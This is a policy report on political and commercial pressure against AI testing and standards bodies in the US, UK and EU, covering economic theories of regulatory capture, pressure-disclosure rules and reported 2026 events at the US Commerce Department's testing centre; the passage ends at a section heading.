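# Pressure on AI standards bodies and safety overseers, and rules to disclose it

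## The bodies that test, approve or halt AI systems, and what counts as pressure on them

AI oversight means finding out what AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and whether the companies that build them follow the rules. An *overseer* is any public or private body that tests, audits, certifies, approves or can halt AI systems, or that writes the standards others use to do so. Most overseers are new. Britain set up its institute for testing advanced models in November 2023, and several American states passed laws on private verifiers only in 2026.

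An unfavourable test result can delay a product launch or embarrass a government that has staked its economic policy on AI. Companies and ministers therefore have reason to want to influence what overseers find and when they publish it. How they might do so depends a good deal on who pays the overseer, who picks its head and what actions its findings can lead to. In December 2026 the main overseers in the United States, Britain and the European Union stood as follows.

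| Overseer | Who funds it | Who appoints its head | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre | Congress, with a federal loan on top | The administration; an acting head fills the post | Only advise |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The British government | The British government | Advise and publish; it cannot halt |
| EU AI Office | The EU budget | The European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, through the Commission |
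| JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards | National standards bodies, and employers who pay for their experts' time | The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC | Nothing directly; it writes standards |
| METR, a private evaluator | Donors | Its own board | Only publish |
| State-designated independent verification organisations (IVOs) | No settled model; companies pay where they commission the work | Their own owners or boards; the state decides who qualifies | Only issue findings |

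### What stands behind the table

Only the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can take a model off the market. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission has held these powers since August 2026, but providers do not need the Office's approval before launching a model.

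The American centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) set out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay inside NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

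CAISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed the centre. When the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models that year, it used export controls, and CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decision.

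Published figures for the centre's funding differ because one includes part of a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The director's post fell vacant in July, when a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head. ABC News found that the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

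AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's allocation, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised it a further £120 million in October. AISI has no more formal power than its American counterpart. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it neither approves nor bans models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that it cannot compel a company to share one. It sees models before release because the companies agree to show them.

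AISI is also close to the centre of government. In 2026 it moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which sets strategy and works to draw economic growth from AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer counts such links as a strength because they get AISI's findings a hearing that CAISI's do not get. The links also make it easier for the government to give AISI instructions.

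The remaining overseers hold no public office. METR is an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Like other private evaluators, it needs a company's consent to test a model before release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. This lets testers see more, but the company still decides which testers to admit.

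An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. California's scheme, which became law in September 2026, does not require developers to use an IVO.

JTC 21 drafts *harmonised standards* and does no testing. Once the Commission has officially cited one of these technical standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with EU law. A weak clause in a standard can matter more than a weak test, because the clause benefits every company that follows it.

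### External pressure

*External pressure* is an attempt by someone outside an overseer's decision procedure to change the overseer's findings, timing or publications through a threat, a reward, an order or a private appeal. An attempt counts even if it fails. The decision procedure consists of the steps and people through which the overseer normally reaches and releases a result. Only people without a role in those steps count as outside it.

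Much influence falls outside this definition, and should. A company that files a public comment against a draft standard wants to change the outcome as much as one whose chief executive rings a minister, but rivals and critics can read and answer the comment, and the overseer suffers no consequences for disagreeing. Such influence is *open argument*. OpenAI's call on policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which ABC News mentions, counts as open argument if OpenAI made it in public and asked for nothing in return, even though it concerned an overseer's budget.

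*Lawful direction* is harder to separate from pressure, because it too can take the form of an order. It is an instruction from someone the law places above the overseer, on a matter the law lets that superior decide, given in any form the law requires. A minister who tells a testing institute to look at biological risks before chemical ones is normally doing her job. If she tells it to change a result, she is probably overstepping her role, since the institute exists so that someone other than the minister does the testing. Some legal systems draw the line with a *published override*, which lets the minister overrule an independent body only by a written direction that she makes public.

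A recent British case shows a prime minister openly directing an overseer. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the head of the government they serve in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* then announced that Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, which had briefed him on growing risks. His request publicly changed what an overseer published. If he had instead asked the directors to keep the letter private, he would have used the same authority, and the public might never have known the letter existed.

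*Technical correction* of an error can also change a finding, and is often made privately. It differs in that the overseer can check it. Kalkar and colleagues sketch a procedure for handling corrections to IVOs' findings. The company sends its documented reasons for disputing a finding to both the IVO and the body that designates IVOs. The IVO retests where the company has made changes, a panel that took no part in the original evaluation considers disputes of substance, and unresolved disputes stay visible in the record.

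Three invented cases test these distinctions.

Suppose a government institute plans to publish on Monday a finding that a new model can help an amateur break into the controls of a water utility. On Friday the minister calls the director and asks her to wait until a trade summit is over. If the institute's rules give ministers no part in setting publication dates, his request is pressure, however polite. If a statute lets him postpone publication for thirty days on security grounds by signed order, and he signs one, it is lawful direction, even if his reasons are poor. The case is harder if the institute is inside the minister's own department and nobody has written down who sets the dates. The definition doesn't settle that case, because there is no procedure for the minister to bypass. The practical solution is to write the procedure down before such a request arrives, and to leave at least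 the findings to the testers.

In the next case, a company reads a private evaluator's draft report and replies that the evaluator will not see its next model if a certain paragraph stays in. This is pressure on a publication by threat, and the threat counts even though the company has every right to end the arrangement. Suppose instead that the company does not comment on the draft, but six months later gives the evaluator four days with the new model rather than the usual three weeks. The company may be punishing the evaluator, or it may be rushing the launch. Without a message linking the shorter access to the paragraph, an outsider cannot tell which, and the evaluator may not be able to either.

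A company might write privately to an evaluator to say that a test is faulty because the scoring script counted correct refusals as failures, and attach the logs. The evaluator reruns the script, finds that the company is right, and changes the finding. The definition's "private appeal" should not cover this letter, even if a literal reading might, because the evidence would have counted the same from any sender. If the letter also mentions that the company is reviewing its testing partnerships this month, that sentence is pressure, but the rest is still a correction. An overseer has to be able to accept the correction while recording the pressure.

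Pressure of these kinds travels by a few routes:

- The political channel runs through appointments, dismissals, budgets, reporting lines and orders about what to publish.
- The legal channel runs through lawsuits, threats to sue and the enforcement of confidentiality agreements.
- The commercial channel runs through access to models, fees, donations and offers of work.

CAISI and AISI are exposed to both political and commercial pressure, because politicians control their budgets and companies control access to the models. Britain is further exposed because the leading developers are mostly American. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about AISI's access and conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement is. METR doesn't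 answer to a minister, but it does depend on companies for access. The EU AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, so it is less vulnerable to a refusal of access and more vulnerable to a lawsuit.

JTC 21 fits this scheme badly because experts from companies sit on the committee and help draft the text. A company that wants a weaker standard can argue for it inside the committee, without needing to apply external pressure.

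### Regulatory capture

A body like JTC 21 might instead suffer from *regulatory capture*, in which an overseer's decisions steadily shift away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it oversees. Unlike pressure, which somebody applies on a particular day, capture shows only across many decisions, and there may be nobody to blame.

The pool of people qualified to evaluate AI systems is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies under test, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The two groups share professional networks, friends and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator in that position may play down a finding without being asked to, or never think of a test that would have revealed a problem. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this could create an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny of evaluators' practices and findings.

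So either pressure or capture can occur without the other. An overseer that resists a threat has been pressured but not captured. A government might also pressure a testing body to fail the model of a company it dislikes. That would corrupt the result, but it isn't capture as defined above, because the decision goes against the overseen company's interests.

If threats work often enough, staff learn what provokes them and avoid it, and the threats stop. A year without threats might therefore mean that nobody tried to influence the overseer, or that nobody needed to any longer. Corrections can also bias an overseer's work. A company has a strong incentive to report faulty tests that make its model look dangerous, and little incentive to report those that make it look safe. Each correction may be sound, but the overseer's published results will still drift in the company's favour unless someone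 else looks for errors that favour the company.

Capture is also hard to diagnose when a body has more than one public purpose. NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and charges it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation as well as with testing. A decision that pleases the industry might therefore mean that CAISI is neglecting one duty or that it is carrying out another.

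### Disclosing pressure and disclosing interests

A *pressure disclosure rule* is a duty to record attempts to influence an overseer and to publish them, at once or after a delay. In a simple version, the person who takes a call records who called, when, what the caller wanted, and what the caller offered or threatened. The overseer later publishes this record and what it did in response. The rule doesn't forbid any of these attempts, so a minister may still call and a company may still withdraw its model. It is meant to make people ask for less because they expect their requests to be published, and to help readers judge a finding by showing them who tried to change it.

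A pressure disclosure rule covers what other people do to an official, while many other rules about independence cover the official's own ties. A *conflict-of-interest disclosure*, for example, is a duty to declare one's financial or personal ties, such as shares, a former employer or a spouse's job. The Illinois law of 2026 on audits of large AI developers also addresses ties. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies.

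A declaration of interests may not reveal pressure on an official. A tester who owns no shares and has never worked for an AI company has nothing to declare, even if a minister is threatening her budget. A colleague who holds stock in a former employer must declare it even if that employer never contacts him. Officials know their own shareholdings and can list them once a year, but an approach comes without warning, often by telephone, and may leave no record unless the recipient writes it down.

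## What economic theory says about pressure on overseers and its disclosure

Economists have studied influence on regulators for more than fifty years, usually taking railways, oil companies and monopolies as their examples. They model companies, officials and politicians as responding to incentives. These models leave out a good deal, but they help explain who has a reason to press an overseer, why an overseer might give way, and which of these incentives a pressure disclosure rule could change.

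### Why pressure can work

One explanation is that only those with enough at stake pay attention to regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit most from it. He used the example of American oil import quotas, which he thought cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He expected informed voters to reject the quotas if asked directly. But each consumer lost only a little and had no good reason to study a policy he could hardly affect, while the oil companies gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries could expect all ten to work to elect someone else.

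Stigler's evidence was uneven. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railways ran short hauls, which was where trucks competed best. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He also tried to explain why some states began licensing an occupation earlier than others, but admitted that the results were weak. His article still became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

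The same imbalance exists in AI testing. A company whose launch depends on one test result cares far more about that result than does any one of the millions of people who each bear a small part of the risk. Stigler's theory also gives a reason to favour disclosure. He thought the weak preferences of large groups would be neglected less often in politics if citizens could get information more easily, and a published record of pressure is easy to get.

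A company also knows more about its product than the people who regulate it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a firm, an agency that regulates it, and a Congress that relies on the agency for information. The firm has either low or high costs. Because Congress covers those costs, a low-cost firm can profit by passing itself off as high-cost. The agency sometimes learns the truth. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it found nothing. The firm will pay the agency to do this, up to the profit it would lose if Congress learned the truth.

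Call that profit R. Each dollar of benefit that reaches the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste and legal risk of passing the benefit on. The agency can therefore gain at most R/(1 + λ) by keeping quiet, and Congress must reward an honest report by at least that much. If R is 60 and λ is 0.5, the agency could gain 40 from silence, so Congress must either pay it 40 for honesty or change the firm's contract so that the firm has less to lose. Laffont and Tirole found that the best policy does some of each. If a new law raised λ to 2, a reward of 20 would be enough.

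In this model, a pressure disclosure rule would work by raising λ. It would have to cover more than payments, because Laffont and Tirole considered cash bribes uncommon. They gave more weight to the hope of a later job with the firm, friendships, the firm's restraint in publicly criticising the agency, and favours for politicians with influence over the agency.

In the model, a group has more influence when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, a result that Laffont and Tirole (1991) kept in the published version. In one variant, the firm gains if the agency hides that costs are low, because the firm then keeps its profit. Local residents gain if the agency hides that costs are high, because an uninformed Congress then orders less production, and so less pollution. The two groups want different things, but their pressures add up. Customers who want more production gain nothing from hidden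 information and have no influence. In AI testing, a company may want a worrying result buried to protect a launch, while a minister wants it buried to avoid alarm before an election. The overseer can satisfy both by reporting that it found nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell that report from an honest one.

An overseer can also receive too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that Congress and the courts had failed to require anyone to filter what participants send to American agencies, so participants have reason to send too much rather than too little. In a later version of the article, Wagner (2011) put part of the blame on legal doctrines meant to bring agency decisions into the open, because they gave participants a reason to overwhelm agencies with complex material until only well-informed insiders could follow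 the decisions. An AI company could do something similar by answering a three-page finding with ten thousand pages of logs two days before publication. Even if every page were accurate, a small testing team would have to delay the finding or publish it without having read the reply.

Wagner's argument that transparency rules helped cause the problem complicates the case for disclosure. A published record is an easy source of information only if somebody can read it. If an overseer has to publish every email and conference greeting, a company can hide one threat among hundreds of courtesies.

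### Adding threats to bribes

In the bribery models, an official can always refuse and be no worse off. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) drops that assumption. The title refers to the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges between silver (a bribe) and lead (a bullet), but the model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press.

Let c be an official's loss from giving in, through guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of detection. Let b be the bribe a group offers and t the harm it threatens if she refuses. The official gives in when b − c ≥ −t, or equivalently when b ≥ c − t. If c is 10 and the group makes no threat, it has to pay 10. If it credibly threatens a harm of 6, it has to pay only 4. The official then loses 6 whether she refuses and suffers the harm or gives in and receives 4 against a loss of 10.

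Threats therefore make officials cheaper to influence, so influencing them becomes worthwhile for groups with less at stake. Dal Bó and colleagues also predict that able people will avoid jobs in which they expect threats. That could badly hurt AI overseers, because the people who can test advanced models can also work for the companies that build them.

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bo and Di Tella, 2003) presents an earlier model in which groups influence policy even though all officials are honest and the groups can only threaten them.

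In the 2006 model, disclosure raises c, because an official who gives in is more likely to be detected. It can also make it impossible to give in at times, for instance because a superior or a journalist is watching. The group must then carry out its threat, which is expensive, or lose credibility.

A footnote by Dal Bó and colleagues suggests another use for disclosure. A smear or a lawsuit can backfire, because the public may take it as a sign that the target is honest. The attack can still work if the accusation could have come from a legitimate source and the public does not know who was behind it. A record that names the source could therefore weaken the attack, though the target would still have to pay any legal bills. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the president of Argentina's central bank, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because he had trouble recruiting them while banks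 found it easy to sue their regulators. He resigned when Congress refused. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, immunity reduces corruption where courts are poor at telling false accusations from true ones, and increases it where courts are good at this.

### When influence counts as capture

A decision that pleases a company does not prove that the company caused it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed that anyone who alleges capture should have to show three things:

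- a public interest, defined clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- intent and action by the industry to move policy away from that interest;
- an actual shift in policy, of which the industry's action plausibly caused a significant part.

Suppose a government institute drops a test of hacking ability from its standard set after two meetings with a developer. A critic first has to explain why the test served the public, perhaps by pointing to a statute that tells the institute to examine cyber risks. She then needs evidence that the developer asked for the change and wanted it for its own benefit. Finally, she has to address the possibility that the institute would have dropped the test anyway. Her case is weak if the institute's staff had complained for a year that every new model passed.

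A pressure record would help most in establishing intent and action, which critics otherwise have to infer from the result. Its dates would also help establish causation by showing whether the staff's complaints came before the developer's request. The record would not help define the public interest. This gap matters for a body like the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which has to both test the industry's products and serve as its contact point.

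The test is hard to apply where officials and companies think alike. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory, in which organised interests win because they have more at stake, with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to think the way it does. In that case, nobody needs to ask for anything, so there may be no action to prove or record. This may mean that Carpenter and Moss ask for too much, but without some proof of intent, a critic could say that any official who agrees with a company has been captured, including one who agrees because the company is right.

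### A worked example of deterrence

A simple calculation shows how disclosure might deter pressure. All the numbers are illustrative. An actor considers whether to press an overseer, and let

- q be the chance that the overseer yields;
- G be what the actor gains if it does;
- k be the effort of applying the pressure;
- p be the chance that the public learns of the attempt;
- C be what exposure would cost the actor.

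Pressure pays if q·G > k + p·C. In every row of the table G is 100 and k is 5.

| Situation | q | p | C | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does pressure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is unlikely | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80 | 40 | 13 | Yes |
| Exposure is likely | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 45 | No |
| Exposure is likely but harmless | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Exposure is unlikely, but publicity stiffens the overseer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 13 | No |

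In the first two rows, disclosure works by making exposure more likely. With these numbers, applying pressure is no longer worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.44, so a rule that raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 would not deter pressure.

Publication also depends on someone recording the attempt. Suppose the overseer publishes every entry in its record and the public can't learn of an attempt any other way. Then p is the share of attempts that staff record. If they record three in ten, the expected cost is 29 and pressure is still worth applying.

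When C is zero, disclosure does not deter pressure, however high p is. A minister who has already attacked an overseer in public has little to lose if the overseer publishes his private complaint. If his supporters like to see him get tough with officials, C might even be negative, and a higher chance of publication would make pressure more attractive. Disclosure probably deters a company that markets itself as careful about safety more than it deters a politician who campaigns against regulators.

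In the last row, publicity changes the overseer's behaviour. An official who expects outsiders to compare her decisions with the requests she received has more reason to refuse. The rule also gives her a polite way to refuse, since she can tell the caller that she has to write the request down. This can work even if few attempts become public, as long as she believes the record will count. It is less reliable against an actor who does not fear exposure. With C at zero and q at 0.1, the expected gain of 10 still exceeds the cost of 5, and q would have to fall below 0.05 before pressure stopped being worthwhile. Only evidence such as experiments on disclosure can show how far publicity lowers q.

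A government can also reduce G, the remedy Laffont and Tirole emphasise. If several overseers test the same AI model, a company gains less by silencing one of them. In the first row, reducing G from 100 to 30 makes pressure unprofitable because the expected gain falls to 12, below the cost of 13. Stigler would probably have approved. He thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured an industry, and wanted reformers to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the companies.

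### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats pressure as observable, but many threats are never spoken. A month before he settles an institute's budget, a minister can ask its director how the report is coming along, and the director will understand the threat. An honest entry in the record would say that the minister asked about progress. Readers who know the date of the budget decision might infer a threat, but he can deny it, so exposure harms him much less than it would if he had made the threat openly.

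Anticipatory compliance leaves even less to record. If the director softens a finding because she guesses that the minister would object, he gets what he wants without effort or risk, so k and p in the example are both zero. Similarly, in Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress designs its rules so that the agency never takes a bribe, but the possibility of bribery still makes policy worse, because Congress has to pay the agency more and give the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole compare attempts at capture to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent capture to the larger part under water.

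People who want influence can also change their methods. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of politicians and organised crime (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023), found that better-paid officials did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminal groups turned to violence against them. AI companies are not criminal gangs, but a rule that makes one method harder to use gives them a reason to switch to others too. If an overseer has to record calls from companies, a company can ask a trade association, an investor or a friendly legislator to call instead. It can also say nothing and give the overseer less time with its next model. A rule that covers only meetings would miss most of these methods.

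Finally, an overseer may decide not to report pressure. A director who needs the same minister's goodwill next year may think one entry is not worth the conflict. An evaluator that depends on a company for access could lose more by publishing a threat than by resisting it quietly. An official who gave in has a stronger reason for silence, because the entry would expose her as well. The published record is therefore likely to overrepresent failed attempts, and a reader who took it as a fair sample would overestimate how often overseers resist pressure.

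### Should politicians control overseers?

Some critics of protecting overseers from outside influence think the danger lies in creating a powerful overseer in the first place. They draw on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to officials and politicians and assumes that they pursue their own interests as other people do.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator for AI. He expects AI companies to try to shape its rules, but he worries at least as much about groups that may lose business to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A central regulator would give them a single "legal chokepoint" at which to lobby. They could ask, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing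 the Future*, is more worried about the large technology companies, which he expects to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

The argument also applies to politicians. Control of a body that can halt the release of an AI model would be useful to any government that wants to reward friendly companies, punish hostile ones or influence what AI systems tell their users. The more independent and respected the body is, the more useful it becomes to whoever gains control of it. On this view, a disclosure rule might do harm by making the body look trustworthy enough to be given powers it should not have.

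Ball would instead let government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. He also doubts that Congress would fund a public regulator properly, and expects donors to support private ones. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* supports part of his reasoning. It argues that an institution's efficiency depends less on whether it is a regulator, a court or a private arrangement than on features such as whether it is centralised or faces competition.

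Competition would reduce G, because no single body would control the whole market, but it would also make pressure easier to apply. A company that dislikes a strict certifier can move to a lenient one, and the remaining certifiers will notice without being threatened. A pressure record would show only a lost customer. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. He also concedes that interest groups are likely to lobby under any form of AI regulation, so his argument supports comparing imperfect bodies more than having no public overseer. The chokepoint argument is also weaker against bodies such as the Commerce Department's centre and AISI, which cannot issue binding rules or stop a release. Lobbyists would still have reason to influence their findings, but capturing these bodies would not give them control of the market.

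Democratic theory raises a different objection. Voters cannot remove the head of a testing institute as they can a government. When an overseer decides how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable, or how long a useful product should wait, it makes a value judgment that technical skill gives it no special right to make. Ball argues that trade-offs between economic interests belong to legislatures for this reason. Dickinson adds that regulators who work through informal guidance escape democratic accountability. If they are right, an elected minister who tells an overseer what to do may be correcting a lack of democratic control, and it would be unfair to list her instruction beside a company's threat. Whether elected leaders should be able to direct agencies is a separate question from how far American law lets a president do so.

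The democratic argument is strong for priorities and decisions but much weaker for findings. A minister can decide that a model's economic benefits justify its risks, and voters can judge her for it. An election gives her no authority over whether the model broke into a test network, and if she has that result changed, voters lose the information they need to judge her decision. The argument also gives little support to secret instructions, because voters cannot hold a minister responsible for an order they never hear about. A published override fits the argument better than a private phone call or a completely independent overseer, because the minister makes the final decision and has to defend it.

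Disclosure can still make ministers reluctant to ask legitimate questions, and a few instructions will concern security and can't be revealed immediately. A disclosure rule also gives unelected officials some power over elected ones. A director who carefully records every call from a minister she dislikes but omits calls from a company she admires could damage a government without writing anything false. The rule would have to bind the director as well as the people who call her, and someone else would need to be able to check her records for omissions.

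## Reported government pressure on AI testing bodies

Most reported government attempts to steer an AI testing body in 2026 concern the US Commerce Department's small testing centre, which was called CAISI until the autumn. Between April and November, it lost two directors, stopped publishing its results and, according to several reports, came under closer White House control. Officials confirmed only some of this, and the rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

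| When in 2026 | Event | What officials confirmed | What unnamed people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's post within days | Commerce chose Chris Fall instead | The White House forced Burns out over his past at Anthropic |
| May | A notice about testing agreements disappears from the web | Nothing | White House officials told CAISI to remove it |
| June | CAISI reportedly stops publishing model assessments | Nothing | The national cyber director and others told it to stop |
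| July | Fall resigns | The resignation | His appointment was always temporary |
| August | Congress asks about the missing reports | One senator had asked in a signed letter in June | Nothing |
| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI | The new name | Nothing |
| October and November | News outlets report that CAISSI officials will answer to the White House | Nothing | The centre's work needed better coordination |

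### Four days in April

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before Commerce hired him to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Two of the Post's anonymous sources said his time at Anthropic worried officials. One added that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection beforehand.

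Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

Commerce gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal, which published the story, corrected an earlier version that had said Burns would leave CAISI. The two accounts may agree on timing, because most people are still onboarding in their first week, but they disagree about who made the decision.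 Commerce did not publicly explain the change.

Dean Ball, who advocates private certifiers and once advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that Burns had obviously lost the job because of his association with Anthropic. Ball added that Burns had given up valuable stock in the company and moved across the country. Ball inferred the reason and did not claim to have witnessed the decision.

The reported objection to Burns was about his link to Anthropic, a company the White House disliked. A general rule against recent employees of AI companies would also have covered OpenAI, and it would have ruled Burns out before Commerce hired him. There is a good reason to keep a recent Anthropic employee from testing Anthropic's models: Burns had given up his stock, but he would still have had friends at the company. If the reports are right, CAISI's staff learned that they could lose their jobs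 over a link to Anthropic. But the removal counts as external pressure only if somebody meant it to change what the centre found or published, and no report says that anyone did. Whether the law allowed the removal is a separate question.

### The centre stops publishing

In May, a notice disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. It had described agreements for CAISI to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer noted that the department did not explain the removal.

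The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the notice down while the administration completed an executive order on AI security. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also cited them as saying that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally. The White House's spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

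President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. According to Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, it told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote the letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He relied on the Journal's report for the claim that publication had stopped, so his letter is evidence of concern in Congress but does not independently confirm the instruction.

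The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* dated Congress's first questions to August, two months after Budd's letter. It did not say which members had asked or whether they received an answer. It reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

The date of the halt is uncertain. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, from July, mentions published CAISI assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI released the DeepSeek assessment on 1 May, before the reported instruction, but NDTV gave no date for the GLM-5.2 assessment. If that one came out after 9 June, CAISI either had an exception for Chinese models or stopped later than the Journal's sources suggested.

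In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. It is unclear whether the White House has released it since. Coverage of the centre in October and November did not mention a published text, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Without the text, outsiders cannot check who decides when to release results, or whether Cairncross has any say.

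### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

One might have expected CAISI's findings to matter most when the government decided whether people could use a particular model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were Anthropic's most advanced models in June, when the Commerce Department cited national security and told the company to end foreign access to both, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

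CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. Politico named seven officials involved in the first discussions of Mythos, none of them from CAISI.

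Fall had a larger part in the later talks with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Politico report that he was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Transformer also reports that he held technical meetings with the company, but it credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing Commerce to reopen access. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

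The evidence on GPT-5.6 is thinner. Transformer called CAISI's role peripheral there too, but didn't describe what CAISI contributed. It also noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI may do better work, but the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing by June, so readers of those documents cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or its findings stayed inside the government.

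None of these accounts includes a claim that anyone asked CAISI to change a result. Decision-makers may not have needed to, since they could act without its advice. A published assessment would have been harder to ignore. If CAISI had announced that a model's safeguards were strong in the same week that Commerce restricted the model, Commerce would have had to explain why it disagreed with its own testers. Officials may therefore want to control what an overseer publishes even when they can safely disregard its private advice.

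### From Commerce towards the White House

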